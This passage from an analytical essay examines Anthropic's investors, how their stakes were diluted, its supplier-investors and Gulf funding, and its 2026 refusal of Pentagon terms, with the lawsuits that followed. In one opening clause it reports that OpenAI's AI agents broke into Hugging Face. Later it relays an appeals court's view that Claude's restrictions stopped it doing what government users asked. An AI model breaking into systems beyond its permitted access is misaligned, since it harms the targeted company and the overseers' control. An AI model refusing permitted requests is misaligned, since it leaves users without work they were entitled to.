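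People who depend on such investors for grants are in a weaker position. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has given more than $580 million to work on AI safety, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. It funds Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reported that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI went public. A group that hopes for some of that money has a reason to be gentle with Anthropic and perhaps to be hard on OpenAI. For now this is a worry about incentives, and finding evidence for it would require comparing what such groups publish about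 each lab.

Some of the ties are personal too. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined the company in 2025.

Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, an unofficial reference page. If so, they no longer stand to profit personally from those shares. The nonprofit still has more to give away when the share price rises, so the move removes only part of the conflict of interest.

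### Do the profits pay for safety work?

Tallinn describes his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, and he says Moskovitz has done much the same. If a lab is going to get its money anyway, Tallinn would rather the profit went to safety research than to a venture fund's limited partners. He adds that he gives more as his wealth grows, and that the shares should do best if AI advances quickly, which is also when the world most needs his donations.

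For years the Anthropic shares can have paid for very little. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and Tallinn has called this a big constraint on his philanthropy. He has also admitted that the policy works badly if dangerous AI arrives very soon, because the money would come too late. Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the main public channel for his giving, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. The stake is now reportedly worth about $18 billion, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*. The 2024 grants come to about 0.2% of that. Tallinn says that about half of his giving isn't listed there, but doubling the figure still leaves it below half of 1%. (The stake was worth far less in 2024, and he couldn't easily have sold it.)

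Moskovitz and Tuna have given away much more. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) puts their donations at over $4 billion, including more than $600 million in 2025. But they founded Open Philanthropy to give away a Facebook fortune, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, so they could have paid for their AI safety work without owning any part of an AI lab. The claim that investing in labs pays for safety is therefore mostly a forecast.

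Anthropic's listing makes the forecast more believable, since the shares now have a market. Many employees still can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, and early investors usually face similar restrictions. Some people may not want to sell even then. Before the listing, Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell, because many of them thought the company was worth more than its price. A donor who expects both a higher share price and an early catastrophe has to choose between holding the shares and selling them sooner to give.

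Charities also remember that after FTX collapsed, its administrators clawed back some of the large grants made by Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. That shouldn't happen to gifts of honestly earned Anthropic shares, but the shares can still fall. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that they closed at around $97 on their first day and were down to about $85 the next afternoon. The same percentage fall would cut an $18 billion stake by about $2.2 billion, more than fifty times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants for 2024.

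Any charitable money from Anthropic will come mostly from people who work there. The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price according to Pollard, or about six times Tallinn's stake. The pledges aren't legally binding, and they don't depend on who invested in 2021. If venture funds would have paid a higher price, the founders would have kept slightly more of the company to give away. Tallinn's investment added only his own $18 billion, less whatever good a venture fund's backers would have done with it.

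Even that is worth only as much as the projects it pays for. Asked later about missing a gain of around 350 times the investment, Dai had no regrets, partly because it is so hard to find people to fund who won't end up doing more harm than good. Tallinn also says that he and his grant advisers keep coming back to whether a project will help or hurt.

### Since the listing

On 5 December 2026, a little over two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Tallinn called for a halt to AI training. He told the BBC that no government yet understood what would happen in the next few years unless it acted, and warned that AI could lead to human extinction, as Faisal reported.

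A halt would probably cut the value of Anthropic's shares, and Tallinn's fortune depends heavily on them. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian-language article, credits the company with making him a billionaire. He is calling for a halt that could cost him much of that fortune, which is about as strong as public evidence of an investor's motives gets. The evidence would be stronger if he had the power to bring about a halt, because he loses nothing if nobody heeds his call.

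Tallinn doesn't have that power at Anthropic. Later funding rounds diluted the early investors' stakes, and the co-founders now control 50.1% of the shareholder votes, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Just after the listing, Amazon's and Google's stakes were worth a combined $316 billion or so, more than seventeen times as much as Tallinn's.

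## Can mission-aligned money keep up with the cost of frontier AI?

The round that Tallinn led in 2021 raised $124 million, which would have covered less than sixteen hours of Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026. Those expenses came to $17.5 billion for the quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic raised $141 billion before its listing, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). In November 2026 it sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the proceeds at $81 billion, above the record of about $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June. Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks running the sale had then used an option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought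 the total to $93.5 billion. About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold shares. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately to its suppliers. Altogether it has raised about $259 billion, of which the first investors supplied roughly one dollar in every 2,000.

Future bills are even larger. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments that this total leaves out.

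No group of worried donors has that much money. Tallinn's $18 billion stake is in Anthropic shares, so he can't invest it in Anthropic again. Moskovitz and Tuna have a separate fortune from Facebook, but the total they have given away, a little over $4 billion, would have covered about three weeks of Anthropic's costs that quarter. Even if sympathetic donors raised $100 billion in cash, that would be less than the listing and the private sale raised together, and less than a tenth of the planned spending.

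The largest pool of charitable money connected with Anthropic comes from the company. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the co-founders' and employees' pledges, the company's matching gifts and a new fund holding 5% of its shares could provide $156 billion for philanthropy. This could make charities very large shareholders, but the pool doesn't pay for computers because most of it is Anthropic's own shares.

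### Labs that lived on donations

A lab can avoid investors by staying a nonprofit. OpenAI started this way and received about $137 million in donations in its first four years, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports. That is close to what Anthropic raised in its first round. The donations paid for early research, but the cost of training a leading model rose from $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to more than $100 million a few years later. OpenAI had already turned to investors by then.

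EleutherAI, the nonprofit that declined a venture capitalist's $100 million, has an annual budget of under $3 million, about what Anthropic spends in 23 minutes. It no longer tries to build the largest open models. Its staff study how AI systems reach decisions and maintain datasets that other researchers use for training. The Allen Institute for AI, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen endowed with $125 million, still releases open models, but it has put more of its effort into work that companies neglect, such as software that detects illegal fishing.

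A nonprofit's mission saves it some money on salaries. When OpenAI was starting out, it offered ten leading researchers jobs for a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted. But the saving has limits, and people who left EleutherAI for companies have tripled or quadrupled their pay. In early 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek's claim to have trained a strong model for about $6 million raised hopes that nonprofits might catch up. The leading labs' spending has since risen sharply.

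These nonprofits can turn down any customer, but a refusal by a lab that doesn't train the most capable models does little to keep those models out of harmful work. Mike Kubzansky, who runs Omidyar Network, accepts that philanthropists can't compete on capital spending, but he thinks they can still do good with small sums. His organisation bought its Anthropic stake explicitly to keep the company to its ethical commitments, though its share of a $5 million investment gives it no means of enforcing them.

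### Who supplied the rest

Conventional investors took over soon after FTX collapsed. In March 2025 Anthropic raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion, partly from Notable Capital, a venture firm that mostly backs very young companies. According to *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026), Notable invested roughly 10% of the American part of its fund, at by far the highest valuation it had accepted in 25 years. The investment puzzled Notable's limited partners, but the firm made it anyway, which suggests that limited partners have less say over a single investment than the simplest account of return pressure implies.

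As the rounds grew, they attracted crossover funds, which buy shares in both private and listed companies and can usually write bigger cheques than venture firms. Altimeter, Dragoneer, Coatue and D1 were among the leaders of Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026, alongside the venture firm Sequoia, according to youraireference.pages.dev (2026). The round was more than 500 times what Anthropic raised in 2021.

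Amazon and Google began investing in Anthropic in 2023. After the listing, Amazon was due to own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The public then bought shares in the offering, up to 20% of which was set aside for individual investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026).

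### How an early stake shrank

Each of these sales diluted the people who had invested in 2021. The effect of one sale is

new share = old share × (1 − new money ÷ post-money valuation)

where the post-money valuation is the value of the company including the new money. Consider a 2021 investor who still owned 1% of Anthropic at the beginning of 2025. (They would have started with more, since FTX's round and others had already diluted the first shares.) The table follows that 1% through four large share sales, assuming the investor neither bought nor sold.

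| Sale | New money | Post-money valuation | Portion sold | What is left of the 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% | 0.94% |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% | 0.87% |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% | 0.81% |
| Listing and private sale, November 2026 | $117.6 billion | $1.5 trillion | 7.8% | 0.75% |

The investor's percentage stake shrinks by only a quarter despite $216 billion of new money, because valuations were so high that Anthropic sold less than 8% of itself in each round.

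The true loss is greater, because these weren't the only new shares. Faisal reports that the three early bets, including Notable's, are now worth roughly 15 times what the investors paid. The company's valuation rose about 24-fold between March 2025 and the listing. If shares bought in the March round are now worth about 15 times their purchase price, the number of shares must have grown by about 60%, and the investor's 0.94% is now nearer 0.58%. Another funding round in September 2025 accounts for some of that growth. Most of the rest probably comes from shares for employees and from convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares.

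Amazon's notes matter most here. It lent Anthropic money in 2023 and 2024 on terms that let it convert the loans at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). It has converted only some of them. If it converted the rest, its stake would rise to 23.8% and everyone else's combined share would fall from 85.3% to 76.2%, a bigger cut than any of the four sales made. (The $1.5 trillion valuation seems to count such future shares already. Amazon's and Google's 28.4% was worth about $316 billion just after the listing, which implies about $1.1 trillion for the shares that exist now.)

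An investor with a 1% stake would have had to spend about $2.2 billion on new shares to stay at 1% through the four sales in the table. Keeping a 10% stake would have cost $22 billion, which is more than Tallinn's whole stake is worth today.

A smaller percentage does not necessarily mean less control, though. The investor who started with 1% never had control, and the diluted stake is worth about fifteen times as much. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the seven co-founders each hold about 240 million shares. Together they own only about a tenth of the company, but a special share gives them 50.1% of the ordinary shareholder vote. Amazon and Google own far more and have almost no votes. The early backers' real loss was their importance to the next funding round. In 2021 Anthropic would have had to find another lead investor if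 Tallinn had said no, but by 2026 his answer made no difference to whether it could raise money.

### Investors who also sell the computers

Unlike a venture fund, a cloud company also earns money by selling the lab computing power. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. If Google earned a 20% profit on its portion, it would make about $24 billion, more than the roughly $20 billion it spent on Anthropic shares in 2026. It could then lose that whole investment and still make money. Such an investor may not mind much if a lab gives up some profit, but it has a strong interest in the lab training and running ever more models.

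Suppliers have also attached conditions to their money. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes an agreement under which Google would provide up to $20 billion more, depending partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. If Anthropic misses the targets, Google can defer the money. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Such contracts create return pressure even without limited partners, and a lab that turned down a great deal of revenue could lose funding as a result.

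The pressure from the revenue targets is hard to judge because Anthropic blacked out the figures in the published contracts, as *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) points out. Anthropic says it has historically beaten the targets. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google's purchase of shares at the listing cut the amount still available from $20 billion to $10 billion. The remaining $10 billion is small beside the roughly $117 billion Anthropic kept from the listing and the private sale after fees. A single refused contract is very unlikely to matter under these agreements.

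The chip company Broadcom supplies Anthropic, owns shares in it and may become a large lender to it. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent on equipment it leases to Anthropic. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued while Anthropic is in breach of certain terms. A lender on those terms has no stake in Anthropic's mission and mainly cares whether the company will have enough revenue to repay it.

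Amazon, Google and Microsoft also help sell Anthropic's models. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, EconoTimes reports. Anthropic warned investors that the three companies "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." Before the filing, the financial data firm PitchBook (2026) had said it would lower one of its scores for Anthropic unless the company showed a credible plan for using several suppliers after 2029.

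Buying computing from several suppliers gives Anthropic some protection. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for nearly all its computing in 2023, but Anthropic buys from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. No single supplier could stop its work, though losing any of them would hurt. Anthropic's contracts also cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but each company can waive its own cap, so the caps offer less protection than they seem to. Amazon's stake is already above 12%, so it has either waived the cap or agreed to measure the stake differently.

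### Gulf money

The need for capital also led Anthropic to seek investors whose values its founders disliked. In July 2025, WIRED reported on a memo in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He said that this would probably enrich dictators and that he wasn't happy about it. But he thought the Gulf states had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without their money.

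Amodei wanted purely financial investments that gave Gulf governments no say in the company. He continued to oppose building the largest AI data centres in the region because he thought control of the hardware was much more dangerous than a share of the profits. He also recognised that a lab hoping a Gulf fund would invest again might find it harder to refuse that government's other requests, even if the fund had no votes.

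A venture firm can exert the same pressure by threatening not to invest in the next round. Abu Dhabi's MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority both took part in the February 2026 round, which Singapore's GIC co-led. Supporters of taking their money can argue that rival labs would otherwise have had it, and that a small stake among many investors gives little influence. Critics can reply that a company founded to handle AI more responsibly has helped to make such deals normal. Both points are reasonable, but the critics' objection is about complicity, and proof that the funds never asked for anything wouldn't address it.

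The listing has probably weakened any influence these funds had, because Anthropic now has plenty of cash and can raise more from the public. Anthropic also has much less choice about its shareholders now that government funds can buy its shares on the stock market like anyone else.

### Can a rich lab refuse whatever its investors think?

Investors' beliefs arguably no longer matter much. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the listing added about $117 billion. A contract worth $200 million a year is about 0.3% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. At 4% interest, the money from the listing alone would earn more than twenty times the contract's value each year.

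Investors were also eager to buy on Anthropic's terms. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) stated that the company must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and that the co-founders would hold most of the ordinary vote. The shares still opened at $111.50, a third above the offering price. Investors who wanted only a profit accepted that the company might forgo some of it, presumably because they expected the rest to be enormous. A lab in this position can use its bargaining power to get much of the protection for its mission that sympathetic investors are supposed to provide.

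But this evidence comes from one company during a boom, and investors are eager because they expect rapid growth. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second, and it returned to an operating loss of $567 million. Its minimum payments to the three cloud companies average very roughly $35 billion a year, about half of its current annual revenue, and it owes them even if it uses less computing power. Mitchell Green of the investment firm Lead Edge Capital said before the listing that Anthropic would have to grow substantially to meet its commitments, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic can easily afford to lose one customer, but it would struggle if it gave up a whole market or if its growth stalled.

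Turning away a military customer would cost Anthropic a fraction of 1% of revenue, but its most worried backers want refusals that it can less easily afford. The halt to training that Tallinn called for would undermine the growth Anthropic needs to pay for its computers. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as a plan to use AI to speed up AI research, with a warning that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

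## What did Anthropic's investors do when it refused the Pentagon's terms?

In February 2026 Anthropic lost its work for the American military because it wouldn't drop two limits on how the military could use its models. The main contract was small, but the government's response threatened much of the company's other business. The founders' principles had never cost investors money before, but now investors stood to lose a lot.

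### The contract and its two limits

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts of the case. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence gathering. The terms had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and attacks targets without a human decision.

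These limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. It can't see what the department asks Claude to do, and it can't alter or switch off a model once the department has it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon planned to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December to March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose targets by itself, and that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's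 life. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

An investor who wanted Anthropic to stay out of warfare altogether would also have been disappointed, because the company wanted to keep the rest of its military business. Claude was helping with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and Axios reported that the armed forces had used it in operations in Venezuela and Iran. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He supported partly autonomous weapons of the kind in use in Ukraine, and thought that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence. Four organisations later told the court that Anthropic's red line overlooks the danger semi-autonomous AI poses to civilians, according to the Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations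 Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026).

### The ultimatum and the lawsuits

On 24 February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei to accept all lawful uses of Claude by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If he didn't, the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the use of a supplier's products in defense work. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. He added that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

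Amodei refused in his statement two days later, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The following afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and went well beyond it by declaring that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Axios pointed out that Nvidia sells to the military and also sells Anthropic the chips it depends on. Taken literally, Hegseth's declaration would have cut off that supply. Hours later, OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon.

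Talks continued regardless. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on contract wording. They didn't reach an agreement, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

Lin paused the ban later that month, Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it, had given it no chance to respond first, and had misapplied a law aimed at saboteurs. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable AI models. Her ruling doesn't oblige the Pentagon to use Claude, and MeriTalk notes that the department can still lawfully end the relationship.

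The Pentagon had also excluded Claude under a second law, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review exclusions under that law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld the exclusion on 25 September. They reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They added that a dispute during an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform. In their view, Anthropic lost the work for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

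Lin had been much less impressed by this kind of evidence. The refusals she examined happened at a public-health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. An unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's role in the operation, and Amodei had since told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. Under the two current rulings, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but it can't make those contractors stop all dealings with Anthropic, which would have been a far greater threat to investors.

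### How investors responded

Most of what is known about investors' behaviour comes from three articles published on 4 and 5 March, within a week of the ban. The articles rely heavily on anonymous sources and contain little about what investors did once the case reached court.

The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives and talked to other investors about possible solutions, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*. Some investors also approached people they knew in the Trump administration. They wanted to prevent a ban covering every Pentagon contractor. They told Anthropic that they still supported it but wanted a settlement. Reuters doesn't report that any of them asked Amodei to drop the two limits.

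Several investors were annoyed with how Amodei had handled the Pentagon. One person briefed on the discussions called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". But some investors thought he could no longer give in, because he would lose the staff and customers who admired him for refusing. On 3 March, he told investors that Anthropic would keep working towards a solution. He was conceding little to them, because he had been negotiating since December.

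Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, declined to take Anthropic's side when the company came up in a meeting with Hegseth, according to two people briefed on the meeting. Other investors said nothing publicly. One was afraid of inflaming the dispute, and another said that Anthropic had asked them to keep quiet, which makes the headline a little harsh.

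The six investors Mathews interviewed disagreed with one another. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap "did not agree" with Anthropic's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but thought that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with fewer constraints, and he disliked that the argument was public. Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital wrote an article in Italian praising Amodei's stand. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected Anthropic to gain overall, and said that Amodei had done the right thing even if the company didn't gain.

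Tohme's view has serious defenders. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued that private companies shouldn't dictate the terms of war to an elected government (O'Neill, 2026, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*). An investor can care a great deal about the dangers of AI and still think elected officials should decide how the armed forces use it.

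#### Whose money was at stake

Lightspeed and Iconiq, the clearest cases of investors with limited partners, worked to calm the dispute, but neither is reported to have threatened to withhold funding. Amazon has no limited partners, and its chief executive passed up an opportunity to defend Anthropic to the one official who could have withdrawn the Pentagon's threat. Amazon had reason to be cautious because it supplied the cloud through which Anthropic reached the military's classified networks, and so had its own relationship with the Pentagon to protect.

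The investors in Mathews's article are harder to classify. Some of the six had bought shares directly and others through special-purpose vehicles, which are companies set up to hold a single investment, often for several people. Mathews doesn't say which investors had used only their own money. All four named investors run investment firms, and their reactions split roughly evenly. On this evidence, knowing whether an investor had limited partners wouldn't have helped much in predicting their reaction.

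The three articles don't name any of the investors who backed Anthropic in 2021 because they worried about AI. Mathews mentions that many early investors have ties to effective altruism but doesn't quote Jaan Tallinn or Dustin Moskovitz. Either of them may have supported Amodei privately. A public defence might have backfired, because Hegseth's announcement had accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, and two of the movement's best-known donors would have been easy targets. Their silence doesn't show whether they would have accepted a loss, but it suggests that Amodei could refuse without their public support.

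#### Investors in court

Some investors took a public position after Anthropic sued, though usually on the government's behaviour rather than on the weapons. Microsoft, which owns shares in Anthropic and sells it computing power, filed a brief in its own name asking for a temporary halt to the designation, according to *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* (Irpan, 2026). Amazon and Nvidia acted through a trade group they belong to, the Information Technology Industry Council. On 4 March the council wrote to Hegseth, without naming Anthropic, to express concern about the use of the designation in a contract dispute. On 16 March the council and three other trade associations filed a brief, according to an announcement by TechNet (2026), one of the four.

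These companies would have had good reason to object even if they thought Amodei was wrong. The ban could have forced them to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and the government could do the same to another supplier. OpenAI, a direct competitor, belonged to the same council and also opposed the designation.

A group calling themselves "values-led investors" came closest to arguing for the right to invest according to a mission. Their lawyers, Norton Law (2026), described them as people who invest in companies that benefit society as well as make a profit. The investors argued that by punishing Anthropic for its principles, the government also threatened investors who choose companies for their principles. The law firm's announcement doesn't say whether any of them owned shares in Anthropic, so they may have had no money at stake.

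### Why the refusal held

No investor is known to have tried to overrule Amodei, and one probably could not have. Amazon and Google had large stakes but almost no votes. The Information later reported that Amodei largely ignores advice from outside a small inner circle, which frustrates some investors. When a director suggested in 2026 that Anthropic run a charm offensive about the benefits of AI, as Microsoft and Facebook had done in their boom years, Amodei rejected the idea because the stakes were "more existential". Since he turned down a director's advice on publicity, he seems unlikely to have let investors decide about autonomous weapons.

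Investors also had little financial leverage that month. Anthropic had raised about $60 billion by then, and half of it had arrived in February, just before the ultimatum, so the company had little immediate need for money from a venture firm that threatened to skip the next round. If the ultimatum had come in January, while the round was still open, investors could have asked for a settlement before investing. Anthropic still needed some goodwill, because it was arranging for employees to sell shares to investors and was expected to go public soon.

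The sum directly at stake was tiny. Mathews put the contract at about 1% of annual revenue, but $200 million was the most it could pay over two years, or $100 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $19 billion a year by early March, so the contract was worth closer to half of 1%. (That $19 billion was a projection from recent sales. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, swore in court that month that the company had earned more than $5 billion to date, as FeedBagel's *Anthropic's Revenue Discrepancy* recounts.)

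Rao's other figures were more alarming. He said hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from defence work was at risk, presumably including sales through contractors. Across the whole business, the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. He had already allowed for the chance that many customers would read the ban narrowly. But Rao was asking a judge for urgent help, so he had good reason to stress the danger.

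Investors were then valuing Anthropic at 20 times revenue, so losing the contract would cut its value by about $2 billion, while losing $3 billion a year of other sales would cut it by $60 billion. Lightspeed and the others probably focused on the designation for this reason. They could easily afford to lose the contract, and several may have thought the two limits were good for business.

Anthropic also had to consider its staff. Kahn (2026), in *In its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic confronts one of the biggest*, reported speculation that some employees would resign if Amodei gave in. Losing its best researchers can cost a lab far more than $100 million a year. Kahn also relays a suggestion from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, that Anthropic might be reluctant to back down because future versions of Claude will learn about their own character partly from news of what the company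 did.

Refusing also brought in customers. Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores, and supporters chalked messages of thanks outside Anthropic's offices. This helps explain why Anthropic stuck to its decision more than why it first refused, since Amodei did so before any of this happened. Also, most of the new users were consumers, while businesses supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue and were the customers a ban would have scared off.

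Anthropic's investors at least tolerated the refusal, and they may have been the sort of people who would. One investor told Mathews about a dinner in 2023 at which Amodei's body twisted as he described the dangers of AI. Anyone who invested after an evening like that knew what kind of company they were backing. A founder who is open about the work he will refuse can attract investors who tolerate his refusal, even if none of them would refuse the work themselves.

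### OpenAI's deal

OpenAI is the closest available comparison. It was also a public benefit corporation with a nonprofit behind it and had made similar promises about AI, and the Pentagon wanted its models in the same month.

It isn't obvious that OpenAI gave way, though. Connie LaRossa, who works on national security policy at OpenAI, told a conference that "our red lines were the same as Anthropic's". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the agreement prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the department already reflected these principles "in law and policy". Amodei told his staff in a memo that the safety arrangements were "safety theater". He later apologised publicly for the memo, according to AllMind AI's *Anthropic takes US government to court*.

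The two companies may have disagreed about whether existing law is good enough. Defense officials told Albergotti that Anthropic's exceptions were unnecessary because those uses were already illegal. Amodei thought some mass surveillance was still legal, such as combining records the government can buy. If OpenAI's contract prohibits only what the law prohibits, it doesn't cover the surveillance that worried him most. If it goes further, the Pentagon gave OpenAI something close to what it had refused Anthropic, and the quarrel was mostly about personalities and politics.

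Some of OpenAI's own staff distrusted the deal. Nearly 900 OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter urging their employers to refuse domestic mass surveillance and autonomous targeting, and OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, left over the controversy, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI therefore also faced the employee pressure that supposedly kept Amodei firm, though perhaps less of it, and that pressure didn't stop the deal.

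#### Conviction or structure?

In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA treats the episode as a test of corporate design. Goldblatt describes OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring as producing the most elaborate system of mission control at any frontier lab, yet OpenAI didn't visibly resist the government. Anthropic, which had fewer formal protections but a leader willing to risk the company, did resist. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the leader's conviction, not the corporate form.

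Delaware designed the public benefit corporation for ordinary businesses that wanted to add a social purpose, whereas OpenAI was a charity that wanted to make profits. Goldblatt argues that in OpenAI's case, the form's legal protection shields directors who move away from the mission. The paper also points out that steady commercial pressure may never trigger a formal check, and that a government can apply more force than any company can withstand.

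Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who study corporate structure, reach nearly the opposite conclusion in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). They argue that OpenAI's restructuring gave its managers a respectable reason to take more contracts. OpenAI's profits now help fund a charitable foundation, which has committed $25 billion to causes such as health, so its managers can present a Pentagon contract as a way to fund charity. Anthropic has no charitable parent, so its managers have to defend each contract as part of developing AI safely, which makes it harder to justify a bad one.

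Both accounts fit what happened, and two companies are far too few to show which is right. Anthropic's founders also designed its structure, so the effects of their convictions are hard to separate from those of its legal form. Goldblatt's account seems closer to how the decision was made, since Amodei conducted the negotiations himself and there is no public sign that the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors had to step in. But a chief executive with the same beliefs might have lost the argument or his job if the board could easily replace him.

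Anthropic's leaders held to their convictions in refusing the Pentagon's terms, but they evidently give way on some other issues. Kahn notes that the company paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case that could have ruined it, and that in the week of the Pentagon's ultimatum it weakened a promise about when it would train new models.

The kind of investors each lab had explains very little about why OpenAI signed with the Pentagon and Anthropic did not. Microsoft owned shares in both labs, and they still made different decisions.

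### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between the February round and the listing in November. Anthropic also sold new shares in that time, so investors who bought in the February round and kept their shares had roughly tripled their money at the offering price.

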